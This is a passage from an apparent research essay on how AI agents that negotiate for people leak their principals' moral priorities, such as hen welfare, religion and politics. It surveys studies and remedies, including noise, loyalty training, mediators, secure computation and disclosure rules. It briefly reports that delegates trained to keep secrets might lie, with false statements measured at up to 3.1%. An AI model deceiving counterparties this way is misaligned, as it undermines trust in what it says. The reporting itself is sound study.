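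Other studies measure how well budgets, rather than moral priorities, can be inferred from behavior. Alavi and Nozari compared estimated and intended spending on headphones. Rani trained programs to infer a buyer's budget from simulated offers. They succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with about 10% for always guessing the average. Liang and Xu compared how well agents served their principals' economic interests with how well the best strategy would do in theory. That comparison doesn't measure how much the agents revealed.

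The closest study of moral values, *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), matched 10,659 agents on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post and comment, with their owners' Twitter accounts. The researchers counted words related to five moral themes, such as care, fairness and authority, in the owners' tweets and the agents' posts. They also had a language model place both on a left-right political scale.

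Owners who used more words on a moral theme tended to have agents that did too, but the correlations were tiny, from 0.023 for loyalty to 0.054 for sanctity. The correlation for political position was 0.061. To rule out that everyone on the site just talked about similar things, Luo and colleagues randomly reassigned agents to owners 10,000 times. All six correlations, for the five themes and political position, were higher in the true pairs than in the shuffled ones.

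With a correlation of 0.054, an observer could infer little about any one person. If the scores followed a bell curve, someone who saw only the agent's posts could correctly guess whether the owner was above or below average about 52% of the time. Among the 29 pairs in which both owner and agent took a clear political position, the correlation was 0.68, which would raise that accuracy to about 74%. That group is very small, and it excludes every agent that did not reveal its owner's politics.

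The true link could be stronger than the measured one, because the researchers had at most ten tweets per owner and word counts are a crude measure of what someone believes. The link could also be different in bargaining, because a delegate buying eggs has to act on its principal's view of hens, while an agent on Moltbook can post about anything.

### A test with paired principals

An experiment could measure moral leakage more directly. Researchers would write several hundred mandates for buyers of different goods, then give each buyer a twin who puts a different weight on one moral concern. Because the weights add up to 1, lowering the weight on hens, for example, means raising at least one other weight. The cleanest solution is to raise all the others in proportion, so that the twins still agree on how much price matters relative to delivery.

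| | Price | Hen welfare | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First twin | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Second twin | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The twins would have the same name, location, order history and fallback offer from another farm. Their delegates would run on the same model and face the same supplier's agent, which would not be told which twin the delegate represented. Each delegate would negotiate several times, because a language model's output varies from one run to the next.

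Using the same model for both twins also helps separate the model's values from the principal's. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses its title phrase to mean that a model's own values shape an answer against the user's wishes, not that a principal's secrets leak. A model that favored animal welfare might push for free-range eggs on behalf of a thrifty buyer, and an observer who saw only that negotiation would attribute the preference to the buyer. In the paired test, the model's preference would affect both twins, and only the difference between them would count as leakage of the principal's secrets.

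Some buyers could have a third version that gives hen welfare the same weight, but only because they like the taste. If an attacker could tell these buyers from those with moral reasons, it must be using something other than the weight, most likely the delegate's wording.

The attacker would be a program that learned from labelled transcripts and then guessed the weights behind mandates it had never seen. If it were tested on mandates from its training, it might do well by remembering a particular buyer's phrases. Both twins would have to be in the training set or both in the test set, since an attacker trained on one could recognize the other and give it the opposite label. Alavi and Nozari took the useful precaution of keeping the answers in separate files that the model reading the transcripts never received. Rewording the mandates, as they did with their profiles, would guard against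 results that depend on one choice of words.

Separate attackers could read only the offers, only the messages or only the timings, to show which of these reveals the principal's priorities. One version of the supplier's agent would negotiate normally, and another would choose its offers to expose how much weight the supplier gives to hens.

The test would need many transcripts to detect subtle leakage. With 400 transcripts, an accuracy of 81% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The researchers would need about 2,400 transcripts to distinguish an accuracy of 52% from the 50% expected by chance.

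### Stereotypes and failed attacks

A supplier might guess that a food cooperative in a university town cares about hens before exchanging any messages. An attacker's success in identifying the cooperative's priority may come partly from this stereotype, so only the improvement over a guess from public facts counts as leakage. Within a pair of twins, that guess is right exactly half the time, because the public facts are identical. With real principals, researchers would have to train a second guesser that sees the public facts but not the transcript. The most informative cases go against the stereotype, such as a cooperative that cares only about price or a steakhouse that cares a lot about hens.

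Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, show how much this comparison can change a result. They studied attackers who know part of a person's record and use a machine-learning model trained on that record to guess the missing part, such as ethnicity. Several earlier papers had reported successful attacks, but Jayaraman and Evans found that those attacks did no better than imputation, which fills the gap from general statistics without using the model. In three of four settings, three of the attacks did worse than always giving the most common answer.

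They then built a stronger attack that examined the neurons inside the model. In one test, each method picked the 100 people it ranked as most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows what percentage of them were Hispanic.

| Other records the attacker had | Imputation | Best attack from outside the model | Attack from inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
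| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

The inside attack, with 50 records, was right about twice as often as imputation, but an auditor who had tried only the outside attack, with 5,000 records, would have concluded that the model leaked nothing useful. Attackers who knew the least beforehand gained the most, so a farm that has never sold to a cooperative may learn more from a delegate's behavior than an experienced supplier does.

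A failed attack on a delegate is weak evidence of safety. If the delegate runs on a model anyone can download, a determined counterparty could run its own copy with different mandates and see which one best reproduced the delegate's messages. An audit that used only a simple classifier would miss what such an attack would reveal. A successful attack sets a lower limit on how much leaks, while a proof of differential privacy sets an upper limit. Such a proof is hard to obtain for free-form messages because it requires bounding the probability of everything the model might write.

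Leakage is also hard to measure for rare kinds of principals. Issa and colleagues prove that the number of observations needed to estimate maximal leakage grows without limit as the rarest value of the secret becomes rarer. A random sample of 1,000 customers might contain one or two members of a small religious group, and the auditor could learn almost nothing about them. Researchers using the paired test can avoid this because they decide how many such principals to include.

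### What leakage costs the principal

Accuracy in guessing a person's priorities does not measure how much a leak will harm that person. In the car negotiations that Cosentino and colleagues ran, sellers understood the buyer's priorities but gained nothing from knowing them. Accuracy also does not measure the harm done by a wrong guess. If a supplier mistakes a restaurant for a group of activists and refuses to deal with it, the test records only a failed attack.

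Liu's method can measure changes in deal value by running the same negotiation twice and, in one version, showing only the counterparty a sentence that states the principal's limit. With two small language models as delegates, the sentence reduced the delegate's share of the available gain by 0.30 to 0.32 in cases where both versions ended in a deal and the delegate had not already revealed the limit. Across all cases the loss was smaller, 0.12 to 0.21, partly because the delegate had often revealed the limit anyway. Deals also became 11 to 18 percentage points less common.

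Those results concern money, but the method would also work with a sentence about hens, as long as the researchers scored each deal by all of the principal's weights. If they scored only the price, they would count it as a loss when the cooperative accepted a higher price in exchange for free-range eggs.

Deal value leaves out suppliers who never make an offer. To find them, researchers could send several hundred suppliers the same enquiry from two buyers who differ only in the religion they signal. If 60% replied to one buyer and 45% to the other, but those who replied quoted both buyers the same prices, comparing deals would show no discrimination.

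Treatment in later dealings is the hardest to measure. Researchers could give the log of the cooperative's egg negotiation to a random half of a group of suppliers, then have the cooperative ask all of them for a quote on something unrelated, such as cardboard boxes. The difference in replies between the two halves would show how much the log helped or harmed the cooperative. Because moral priorities tend to last, the researchers would need to repeat the test months later.

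Asking principals how they were treated would be easier but unreliable. In Project Deal, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when represented by the stronger model and $38 when represented by the weaker one. Of the 28 participants who were represented by each model once across the two mixed markets, 11 preferred their overall results with the weaker one.

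## Ways to limit leakage and what they cost

The cooperative's delegate can make its choices less informative by leaving some of them to chance. Suppose the supplier again offers free-range eggs at the high price or barn eggs at the low price, both with weekly delivery. Half the time, at random, the delegate chooses as usual. The rest of the time, it flips a coin between the two packages. An ethical buyer's delegate then picks free-range eggs with probability

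0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.62,

and a thrifty buyer's delegate does so with probability 0.31 instead of 0.12.

| | No coin flips | Coin flip for half the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Observer's accuracy | 81% | 65% |
| Mutual information | 0.30 bits | 0.07 bits |
| *ε* | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Ethical buyer's expected value | 0.446 | 0.423 |
| Thrifty buyer's expected value | 0.552 | 0.476 |

The ethical buyer loses 0.023, which is worth about 5 cents a dozen to its members. That seems a small loss for cutting the leakage by three-quarters. But the thrifty buyer loses the equivalent of about 8 cents a dozen and has less to hide, so it would probably rather not take part. If only ethical buyers' delegates flip coins, and the supplier knows this, a free-range choice still raises the supplier's belief that the buyer is ethical from 50% to 84%, compared with 86% when nobody flips coins. Randomising therefore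 works much better if a provider makes it the default for all its customers, but the thrifty ones then lose value in exchange for privacy they may not want.

The protection also weakens as the buyer makes more choices. An observer who sees ten of these partly random choices can identify the buyer's type 85% of the time, the same as after two ordinary choices. Without the coin flips, ten choices would raise that to 99%.

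### Why noise does not suit a strict limit

If the members refuse barn eggs on principle, a delegate that flips a coin for half its choices will buy barn eggs a quarter of the time. Over ten contracts, it has a 94% chance of breaking the rule at least once. It could randomise only the price and the delivery schedule, but then the supplier would notice that it never chose barn eggs.

Muñoz Medina, Syed and colleagues prove in *Private Optimization Without Constraint Violations* (2020) that this conflict is general. If a mechanism must never break a limit and must also satisfy strict differential privacy, with no allowance *δ* for rare failures, the best it can do is obey every limit that any principal might hold, whichever ones its own principal holds. A catering service could do this by having all its delegates order food that is vegan, kosher and halal. The orders would reveal nobody's religion,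 but customers who wanted a beef sandwich couldn't have one.

Sometimes no single package satisfies everyone. Suppose a farm delivers only at weekends, one customer refuses Saturday deliveries for religious reasons, and another refuses Sunday deliveries. Each customer's delivery day then reveals which day they refuse, and no amount of noise can hide this without breaking somebody's rule. *Guaranteed Feasibility in Differentially Private Linearly Constrained Convex Optimization* (2024) calls limits that leave no room for change "fundamentally incompatible with privacy". Some earlier methods allowed the noise to break a limit occasionally, which *Differentially Private Linear Programming* (2025) considers unacceptable in many applications, such as when the limit protects someone's safety. Most people who keep a religious rule would probably also object to having it broken occasionally.

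Noise is easier to add to a limit that is a number, as long as it only ever makes the limit stricter. Suppose the members insist that the farm pay its workers at least $15 an hour, and want to hide the exact figure. In the method of Muñoz Medina and colleagues, the delegate raises the figure by a fixed margin *s* and then adds random noise between −*s* and *s*, so it never asks for less than $15. For a single limit, the margin is

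*s* = (Δ/*ε*) × ln((*e*^*ε* − 1)/*δ* + 1),

where Δ is the difference to be hidden. To make $15 hard to distinguish from $14 or $16, with *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0.01, the margin has to be $5.15. The delegate would demand anything from $15 to $25.30, and $20.15 on average, unless the provider capped the demand at the highest wage any customer might insist on. Few farms would agree to that. Muñoz Medina and colleagues also prove that no other method can do very much better. Their own tests, on investment portfolios and internet advertising, came close to the best possible results. But the cost grows with how far one person's data can move the limit, and a delegate's limit may come entirely from one principal.

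### A test with noisy price offers

Rani tested randomised bidding on budgets, using 3,000 simulated negotiations over a single price. Without protection, a buyer's offer in round *t* of *T* is

*o*ₜ = *o*₁ + (*θ* − *o*₁)(*t*/*T*)^*α*,

where *o*₁ is the starting offer, *θ* the secret budget and *α* the speed of concession. With a start of $2,000, a budget of $3,000, three rounds and *α* = 1, the offers are $2,333, $2,667 and $3,000. An observer who knows the formula can work out the budget from the first two offers, and the last one states it.

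The protected buyer adds random noise to each offer, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation

*σ*ₜ = *σ*ₘₐₓ(1 − *t*/*T*)^*β*,

where *σ*ₘₐₓ sets the overall amount of noise and *β* how fast it fades. The noise is largest early on, when a strange offer does little damage, and shrinks as the two sides approach a deal. If the noise pushes an offer above the budget, the program lowers it to the budget.

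Rani trained three kinds of program to guess the budget. With *σ*ₘₐₓ = 0.25 and possible budgets scaled from 0 to 1, their accuracy fell from 82–83% to 33–40%. The agreement rate fell from 97% to 90%, and the talks took 1.43 times as long. Separate runs used different amounts of noise.

| *σ*ₘₐₓ | Attackers' average accuracy | Final price as a share of the budget | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 68.5% | 88.9% | 93.2% |
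| 0.25 | 41.5% | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| 1.00 | 26.5% | 95.4% | 90.5% |

The rising share in the third column is a loss for a buyer, because it means paying more, though Rani treats it as a small gain in utility. With a budget of $3,000, the buyer pays about $195 more at the noisiest setting than at the quietest.

The privacy is also weaker than these figures suggest. The noise disappears just as the offers reach the secret, and Rani's measure of the privacy loss in a round, *ε*ₜ = Δ/*σ*ₜ, becomes infinite when *σ*ₜ reaches zero. Rani therefore kept the noise at 0.05 or more. With Δ = 1, as in the test, the last round still has an *ε* of 20, so the guarantee would allow a single offer to multiply an observer's odds by about 485 million. That is too loose to be useful in practice, and Rani relies on the tests with attackers instead.

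Capping noisy offers at the budget creates another leak. In the last round the planned offer equals the budget, so about half of the noisy offers exceed it and are lowered to exactly that figure. A counterparty that sees the same number twice can guess that it is the budget. Rani recommends a public ceiling instead, such as the highest budget any customer might have. The privacy proof assumes a public ceiling, but the experiments did not use one. With a public ceiling, a delegate could offer $3,100 on behalf of someone who has $3,000, which is the kind of violation that Muñoz Medina and colleagues set out to prevent.

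The three attackers were trained only on unprotected bids, so they relied on patterns that the noise had disturbed. Rani also tested an attacker that adapted to the noisy bids. It was correct 34.1% of the time, compared with 32.5% for an ordinary neural network, and Rani concludes that the protection is robust. But a random forest, one of the original three attackers, reached 40.2%, so the adaptive attacker was not the strongest available. Rani did not report adapting the random forest.

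In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-examined five defenses meant to stop attackers from finding out whose data had trained a model. When they designed each attack for the particular defense and concentrated on the most vulnerable records, they measured about ten times as much leakage as earlier tests had. Rani's figures could also understate leakage, because they are averages over all budgets and nobody has yet attacked the method in this way.

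To apply the method to moral priorities, a delegate could add noise to its weight on hen welfare before each bid, which would make the weight harder for the supplier to estimate. But this takes some care, because Rani leaves multi-issue deals to later work and did not test the method against elicitation attacks.

### Training a delegate to reveal less

Noise in the bids does nothing about what a delegate writes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained small language models to give less away in their messages. During training, a second model played the other side. It saw only the conversation and tried to reconstruct the principal's private facts from the delegate's reply. The delegate's reward was

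*R* = *U* − 0.5*L*,

where *U* measures progress on the task and *L* is the share of private facts that the other side could recover, with the more damaging facts counting for more.

| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Task score before | Task score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |

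Without this training, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3% and GPT-5.5 leaked 19.3%. Instructions to be loyal helped Llama considerably, barely changed Marin, and made Opus slightly worse. Most of the improvement from training held up against an opponent the models had not trained with. When the researchers removed the guessing opponent and checked replies against a list of secrets instead, leakage was 22.6 percentage points higher, which suggests that a delegate learns more from seeing what others can infer than from a list of forbidden facts.

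A delegate might learn to keep secrets by lying. Huang and colleagues checked 500 replies from each model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of them, with similar rates before and after training. The trained models still leaked some information, mostly by adding a supporting fact that nobody had asked for.

These figures cover single replies, and the opponent knew nothing about the principal beforehand. A supplier that has dealt with many food cooperatives would infer more from the same words. Training also cannot hide actions the delegate has to take, such as turning down barn eggs.

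### Disclosing priorities after the deal

The delegate could also withhold the members' priorities until the two sides have a deal, then reveal them to a mediator who looks for a better one. Howard Raiffa proposed this procedure in 1985 and called it a *post-settlement settlement*. The mediator's proposal replaces the original deal only if both sides accept it.

Yang and Nyarko tested the idea with 344 people recruited online. In each pair, one person played a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. The pairs negotiated by text chat, and about half kept whatever deal they reached. For the rest, the language model GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes, and a second agent used both interviews to draft a replacement deal. The model could not see either person's confidential instructions, but each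 person could tell it as much as they liked.

Of the 75 pairs who received a proposal, 65 (87%) adopted it. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did. The proposals kept the original price in 73 cases and added other terms, such as a closing date or help with transferring the domain. Only 12 of the 75 original deals had included any such terms.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Without the mediator | With the mediator |
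|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| Agreement is fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| Satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| Other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| Agreement is clear and workable | 6.17 | 6.21 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. Earlier attempts had done much worse. In a 2016 study cited by Yang and Nyarko, only 21 of 163 pairs with room for improvement ended up with a better deal. Those pairs had to reopen the talks themselves, and the software relied on preferences they had stated before bargaining. The new mediator asked about preferences after bargaining and left each person with a simple decision.

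The satisfaction results are harder to interpret than the adoption rate. The comparison group had no interview, so some of the difference may come from the extra attention the other participants received. The instructions also told those participants to expect an AI system that would look for "win-win improvements". Yang and Nyarko measured satisfaction rather than the value of the deals, and their experiment used a single invented sale in which the stakes were small and nobody had a moral commitment at risk.

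The reason disclosure is safer at this stage does apply to moral weights. A buyer who urgently needs a domain hides the deadline while the price is being negotiated, because the seller could hold out for more. Once they have agreed on a price, the seller cannot raise it without the buyer's consent, even if the seller learns the deadline. In the egg contract, the parties could first agree on cheap barn eggs with daily delivery, and the mediator could then propose free-range eggs at the high price. Even if the supplier learned the cooperative's exact weights, it could not push the members below the 0.5 that the first deal gives them.

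That floor is only as good as the original deal. The supplier may also bargain differently from the start if it expects a second round. And the procedure works poorly for a strict limit. Members who refuse barn eggs on principle would never have signed the first contract, so their delegate would have had to reveal the limit, at least by refusing, before there was a deal to improve.

The supplier also learns from an accepted proposal. If the cooperative gives up the low price to get free-range eggs, the supplier learns as much as it would from a direct choice between the two kinds of eggs, and its belief that the buyer is ethical rises from 50% to 86%. The supplier can learn from a failed proposal too, because if it accepted and the old contract still stands, the cooperative must have refused. The supplier can't use this knowledge to change the current contract, but it can use what it has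 learned about the members when negotiating next year's contract or for other purposes.

### Telling the delegate less

A delegate cannot repeat a reason that nobody gave it. The cooperative could tell its delegate to buy eggs only from farms with a particular free-range certificate, without mentioning the members' views on animals. The headphone experiment offers some support for this approach, since buyers given only a confidential budget revealed far less than buyers given a personal profile. But a rule about certificates affects more of a delegate's choices than a budget does, so the supplier would still see the restriction. It would have less evidence about whether the reason was ethics, taste or a customer's demand.

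The drawback is that the delegate can choose badly in cases the rule does not cover. If a farm keeps its hens outdoors but has no certificate, the delegate will turn it down, though the members might have been delighted with it. It might also accept a certified farm that trims the birds' beaks, because it had no reason to ask about that.

Alavi and Nozari propose three other changes but tested none of them. In the first, an *anonymising intermediary* turns the principal's profile into a generic request before the delegate that talks to the seller sees it. For the cooperative, it might turn two pages about the members' beliefs into a request for eggs from hens with daily outdoor access and untrimmed beaks. This keeps more of what the members want than a bare certificate does, but the intermediary still receives the full profile, and an unusual combination of requirements can identify a buyer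 almost as well as a biography.

With *profile rotation*, the delegate presents a different persona in each session so that a seller cannot build a consistent picture of the person it represents. This is easier when the preferences concern a product like headphones than when they reflect moral convictions. The delegate can vary irrelevant details, but if it poses as someone who doesn't care about hens, it may buy eggs that the person would object to. It would also be lying if it told the supplier that it was shopping for a steakhouse when it wasn't.

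*Aggregation* prevents a seller from linking a conversation to a particular principal. The cooperative could join nine other buyers and order through a group. If the supplier sees only that three of the ten want free-range eggs, it can estimate a 30% chance that any given member does. Members give up some control over their own terms, and the method fails to hide their priorities if they are too alike, as ten animal-rights charities would be.

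### What secure computation can hide

*Secure computation* lets two parties calculate something from their private information without showing it to each other. Each learns only the result and whatever it can infer by combining the result with its own information. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, used it to check, before bargaining begins, whether the prices a buyer and seller would accept overlap. The two sides' programs encrypt their price ranges and calculate the answer jointly. Both sides learn only "yes" or "no", and the check takes about 120 milliseconds on a powerful device. During the talks, each offer comes with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which takes 80 milliseconds and shows that the offer is within the sender's limits without revealing them.

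A yes-or-no check can reveal a lot if the other side can keep repeating it. Suppose the cooperative would pay a premium of between 1 cent and $1.28 for free-range eggs, in whole cents. A supplier able to repeat the check with invented prices could find the exact figure with seven answers, since there are 128 possibilities and each answer can halve those that remain. Such a check therefore needs a limit on how often anyone can run it.

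Roy and Singh report that their system exposed 14 bits of information, compared with 256 for one that ran entirely on remote servers. These figures exclude anything an observer could infer from behavior. The cryptography hides the numbers behind the offers but not the offers themselves, and Roy and Singh acknowledge that quick replies and patterns of concession can still reveal a party's limits.

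In a more ambitious system, the two sides would make no offers. They would enter their weights and no-deal values, and the system would return only a contract. The *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) describe earlier work by Fujita, Ito and Klein on negotiating several issues without disclosing each side's preferences, and raise the question of how much computing such methods need as more agents join.

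But the contract itself is evidence of the buyer's priorities. Suppose the computation picks the package with the largest product of the two sides' gains over their no-deal values, and both types of buyer have a no-deal value of 0.4.

| Buyer's type | Contract | Buyer's gain | Supplier's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | high price, free-range, daily | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.165 |
| Thrifty | low price, free-range, weekly | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.100 |

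If the supplier knows the rule and considers only these two types, it can tell from the contract with certainty which one it is dealing with. After one ordinary choice between two packages, it would have been only 86% sure. The supplier would learn more from the contract even if the encryption worked perfectly, because the computation doesn't make the errors that make a delegate's choices harder to interpret.

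*Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (Ah-Fat and Huth, 2018) explains that better cryptography cannot prevent this. The only remedy is to compute something slightly different. In the example, the computation could return the low price with free-range eggs and weekly delivery for both types of buyer. The contract would then reveal nothing about the buyer's type, and the ethical buyer's score would rise from 0.7 to 0.8. But the supplier's score would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, so it might refuse to use the system.

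Secure hardware has the same weakness, as *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) points out, but it can delete the negotiation data when talks fail. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) describes AI agents that bargain inside a sealed part of a computer, where neither side can watch. This was meant to help inventors, who have to describe an invention to sell it but risk having the buyer copy it. As *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains, the hardware releases the invention and the payment commitment together if the agents reach a deal, and deletes all the negotiation data if they don't.

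The cooperative's delegate could use such a system to discuss the members' beliefs frankly. If the talks failed, the supplier would learn only that they had failed. *Conditional Recall* (2025) suggests that parties could share what they value without it affecting their reputations, which is attractive when those values are religious or political. People cannot prove they have forgotten something, and an ordinary program might keep a hidden copy, so both sides have to trust the hardware and the code running on it.

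All these systems work best when someone has turned the principal's wishes into numbers or fixed rules. But it takes judgment to decide whether a farm treats its hens decently enough for the members. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a capable model judge such questions as a neutral third party, with strict controls on its inputs and outputs and no memory afterward. This would cover cases too complicated for cryptography, but the parties would have to trust the model's judgment as well as its discretion.

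### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Who learns less | Main cost | Whom the principal must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised choices | Counterparty, onlookers and platform, though less so over many deals | Worse contracts; unsafe for strict limits | The provider, to randomise for everyone |
| Training the delegate | Anyone who reads its messages | Training; choices still leak | The company that trains the model |
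| Mediator after the deal | Counterparty, until it sees the proposal | An extra step; needs an acceptable first deal | The mediator and its provider |
| Limits without reasons | Everyone, including the delegate's provider | Mistakes in cases the rule does not cover | Nobody new |
| Anonymising intermediary | Counterparty and the seller's platform | Less tailored requests | The intermediary |
| Aggregation | Counterparty and the seller's platform | Less control over terms | The group's organizer |
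| Secure computation or hardware | Counterparty and platform, apart from the result | Computing time; wishes have to fit a fixed form | The makers of the code and any hardware |

Most of these remedies keep information from the supplier by giving it to someone else. If the members are mainly worried about the company that runs their delegate, using a mediator or an intermediary from the same company makes the problem worse. Withholding their reasons from the delegate helps, because the company never receives them.

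Another option is to run the delegate on the principal's own device, as Roy and Singh do. Their small model predicted negotiation outcomes with 88% accuracy, compared with 94% for the large model it had learned from, and its accuracy fell to 82% when a negotiation covered several terms. The system could send complex cases to a remote server when its confidence was low, but financial data always stayed on the device. A principal with religious or political commitments would want the same exception for those, because hard questions about convictions are the kind the system would otherwise send to the server.

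## Rules for what a delegate should disclose

Software can reduce what a delegate gives away by accident, but someone still has to decide what it may reveal on purpose. The delegate could keep everything confidential unless told otherwise, disclose only what a better deal requires, follow the norms of the setting, disclose whatever the counterparty has a fair claim to know, or obey a signed mandate in which the principal has decided whether to disclose each item. These rules often lead to the same message, so it takes several cases to tell them apart.

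| Principal | What the talks are about | Moral priority |
|---|---|---|
| Food cooperative | A contract for eggs | Gives hen welfare a weight of 0.5 |
| Engineer | A job at a firm with some military contracts | Refuses to work on weapons |
| Tenant | When the landlord may enter for repairs | Keeps the Sabbath from Friday evening to Saturday night |
| Campaign group | Buying a field from a barn-egg farm | Wants to put the farm out of business |

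The campaign group would pay a fair price for the field and then hold a permanent, lawful protest beside the farm's gate to drive away its customers. The farm's owners would refuse to sell to anyone with this plan.

### Confidentiality by default

Human agents in the United States already owe their principals a similar duty. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main rules of American agency law. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Under section 8.05, an agent must not use or communicate the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's. This does not clearly cover an agent that reveals a secret to try to help its principal, so a rule of confidentiality by default would be stricter. Oregon Realtors, an association of estate agents, describes the duty more broadly, as not telling people things that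 the principal wants kept private or that would harm the principal. It adds that the duty does not require an agent to be dishonest.

The main reason for the rule is that a delegate can usually disclose more later, but nobody can make a landlord forget a tenant's religion. The main objection is that a delegate following the rule literally could not do its job. It could not tell the landlord which times were unsuitable, and the cooperative could end up with cheap barn eggs when both sides would have preferred free-range eggs at a higher price. A workable version would let the delegate state the terms its principal needs but not the reasons for them.

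The cooperative's delegate could then ask for free-range eggs without saying how much they matter. The engineer's delegate could ask which projects the job involves and turn down the weapons work without explanation. The campaign group's delegate would say nothing about the protest.

The tenant's privacy depends as much on which terms the delegate requests as on its silence about the reasons. Suppose 2% of tenants keep the Sabbath, and only one in a thousand of the others would ask for no visits between Friday evening and Saturday night. A landlord who receives that request can be about 95% sure that the tenant is observant. If the delegate instead asks for visits from Monday to Thursday, and 30% of other tenants do the same, the landlord's estimate rises only from 2% to about 6%. In exchange for this privacy, the tenant gives up repairs on Sundays and Friday mornings.

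### Disclosing only what a better deal requires

Section 8.01 of the Restatement requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit, and an agent that lost a good deal to protect a harmless secret would serve its principal badly. Under this rule, the delegate reveals a fact only if the principal stands to gain more than it risks, and it chooses the least revealing statement that secures the gain. The cooperative's delegate would disclose that the cooperative ranks the hens above price, because the order of priorities is enough to find the better contract. It would keep the weights and the no-deal value to itself.

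The engineer's delegate would say nothing about weapons if the job could not involve them. If it could, the delegate might wait until the firm made an offer to ask for a clause excluding weapons work. The tenant's delegate would mention religion only if the landlord rejected the proposed times and the reason seemed likely to change the landlord's mind. The campaign group's delegate would stay silent because the truth would end the talks.

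This rule is weak because the delegate has to judge what is worth revealing, and it has information only about the current deal. If a landlord turns the tenant away two years later because of something in the log, the delegate's score will not reflect it. Delegates may also reveal too much in order to finish the task. The agents that Sharma and colleagues tested revealed more when their instructions stressed completing the task.

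### Following the norms of the setting

This rule comes from contextual integrity, the standard Sharma and colleagues used to judge their agents' messages. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who set out the theory in a 2004 law article, argues that privacy does not mean secrecy. In her later work, each norm for sharing information specifies the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. The tenant's delegate may send the landlord a list of access times on the understanding that it is for scheduling repairs. If the landlord forwards the same list to the tenant's next landlord, the tenant has reason to complain because the recipient and the terms have changed.

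Of the five rules, only this one directly covers what the counterparty does with the information afterwards. It also matches ordinary practice in most of the cases. Food buyers routinely specify welfare standards, so the cooperative's delegate could state one freely but would have no reason to mention that some members are vegetarian. Job candidates often discuss which projects they want, so the engineer's delegate could rule out weapons without bringing up the engineer's church. Land buyers seldom explain their plans for the land, so the campaign group could keep quiet about its own.

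But there is little custom yet about what one company's AI agent should tell another's, and some established norms are bad. Landlords in some towns, for example, may habitually ask about religion. Nissenbaum's theory allows people to criticize a norm by asking whether it serves the purposes of the setting, but a delegate would then have to settle a moral argument during a routine task such as booking a plumber. The theory also deals better with what a message says than with what others can infer from it, since a request for no Saturday visits can satisfy every norm of renting and still reveal the tenant's religion.

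### Disclosing what the counterparty has a fair claim to know

The other four rules give little weight to the counterparty, whose agreement is supposed to be voluntary. It is less voluntary if they sign without knowing a fact that would have changed their mind. This is a good reason to make the delegate disclose at least the facts that determine what the counterparty will get from the deal.

It is hard to decide which claims to information are fair. A prejudiced landlord could say that a tenant's religion would change his mind too. One way to exclude his claim is to count only facts about how the principal will carry out the deal or use what they get from it. The supplier would then be entitled to know what kind of eggs the cooperative will accept, and the landlord would be entitled to know when the tenant will open the door, but neither would be entitled to know why. An employer hiring for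 military projects would be entitled to learn before signing that the engineer will refuse to work on them, but not if the job involves only civilian bridges.

The farm's owners have the strongest claim to disclosure in the four cases, because the group intends to use the field against them, but they are often legally entitled to less. Lawyers generally need not volunteer facts to the other side, and the Restatement allows for agents who act for an *undisclosed principal*, one whose existence the other side doesn't know about. Developers use such agents to buy neighboring plots without driving up the price. Under the full Restatement, however, a seller can cancel the contract if the agent falsely denies acting for anyone else and the agent or principal knows that the seller would not have dealt with that principal.

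A delegate that followed the fair-claim rule would also have to act against its principal's wishes. It could avoid betraying a confidence by withdrawing from the talks, as a lawyer sometimes does, but a sudden withdrawal might make the owners suspicious. Principals would be reluctant to brief a delegate that might do this.

### Letting the principal decide in a signed mandate

The best argument for having principals decide item by item what to disclose is that only they know some of the relevant facts. The tenant knows whether the landlord has already seen a mezuzah on the door, and the cooperative's members know whether they are proud of their egg policy or tired of defending it. Agency law gives such decisions considerable force. Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires an agent to stay within its actual authority and obey lawful instructions, and section 2.01 makes that authority depend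 on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants.

A mandate might allow the delegate to tell any supplier that hen welfare ranks above price, to tell only the landlord that the tenant keeps the Sabbath, and to mention the engineer's objection only if the job description includes military work. It could also forbid the delegate to mention the protest. If the plan is lawful, a mandate does not protect the farm's owners.

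Principals cannot list in advance everything a delegate may disclose, and few will try. Someone who spends ten minutes briefing a delegate about a job will not foresee that the delegate may have to explain why they left their last one. A written mandate also creates a new risk by collecting the principal's secrets in one document. If the delegate shows the whole mandate to prove its authority, an entry such as "do not mention my religion" reveals nearly as much as naming the religion. A safer mandate would have a public part that states what the delegate may sign and a private part that states what it may say.

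### Where the rules disagree

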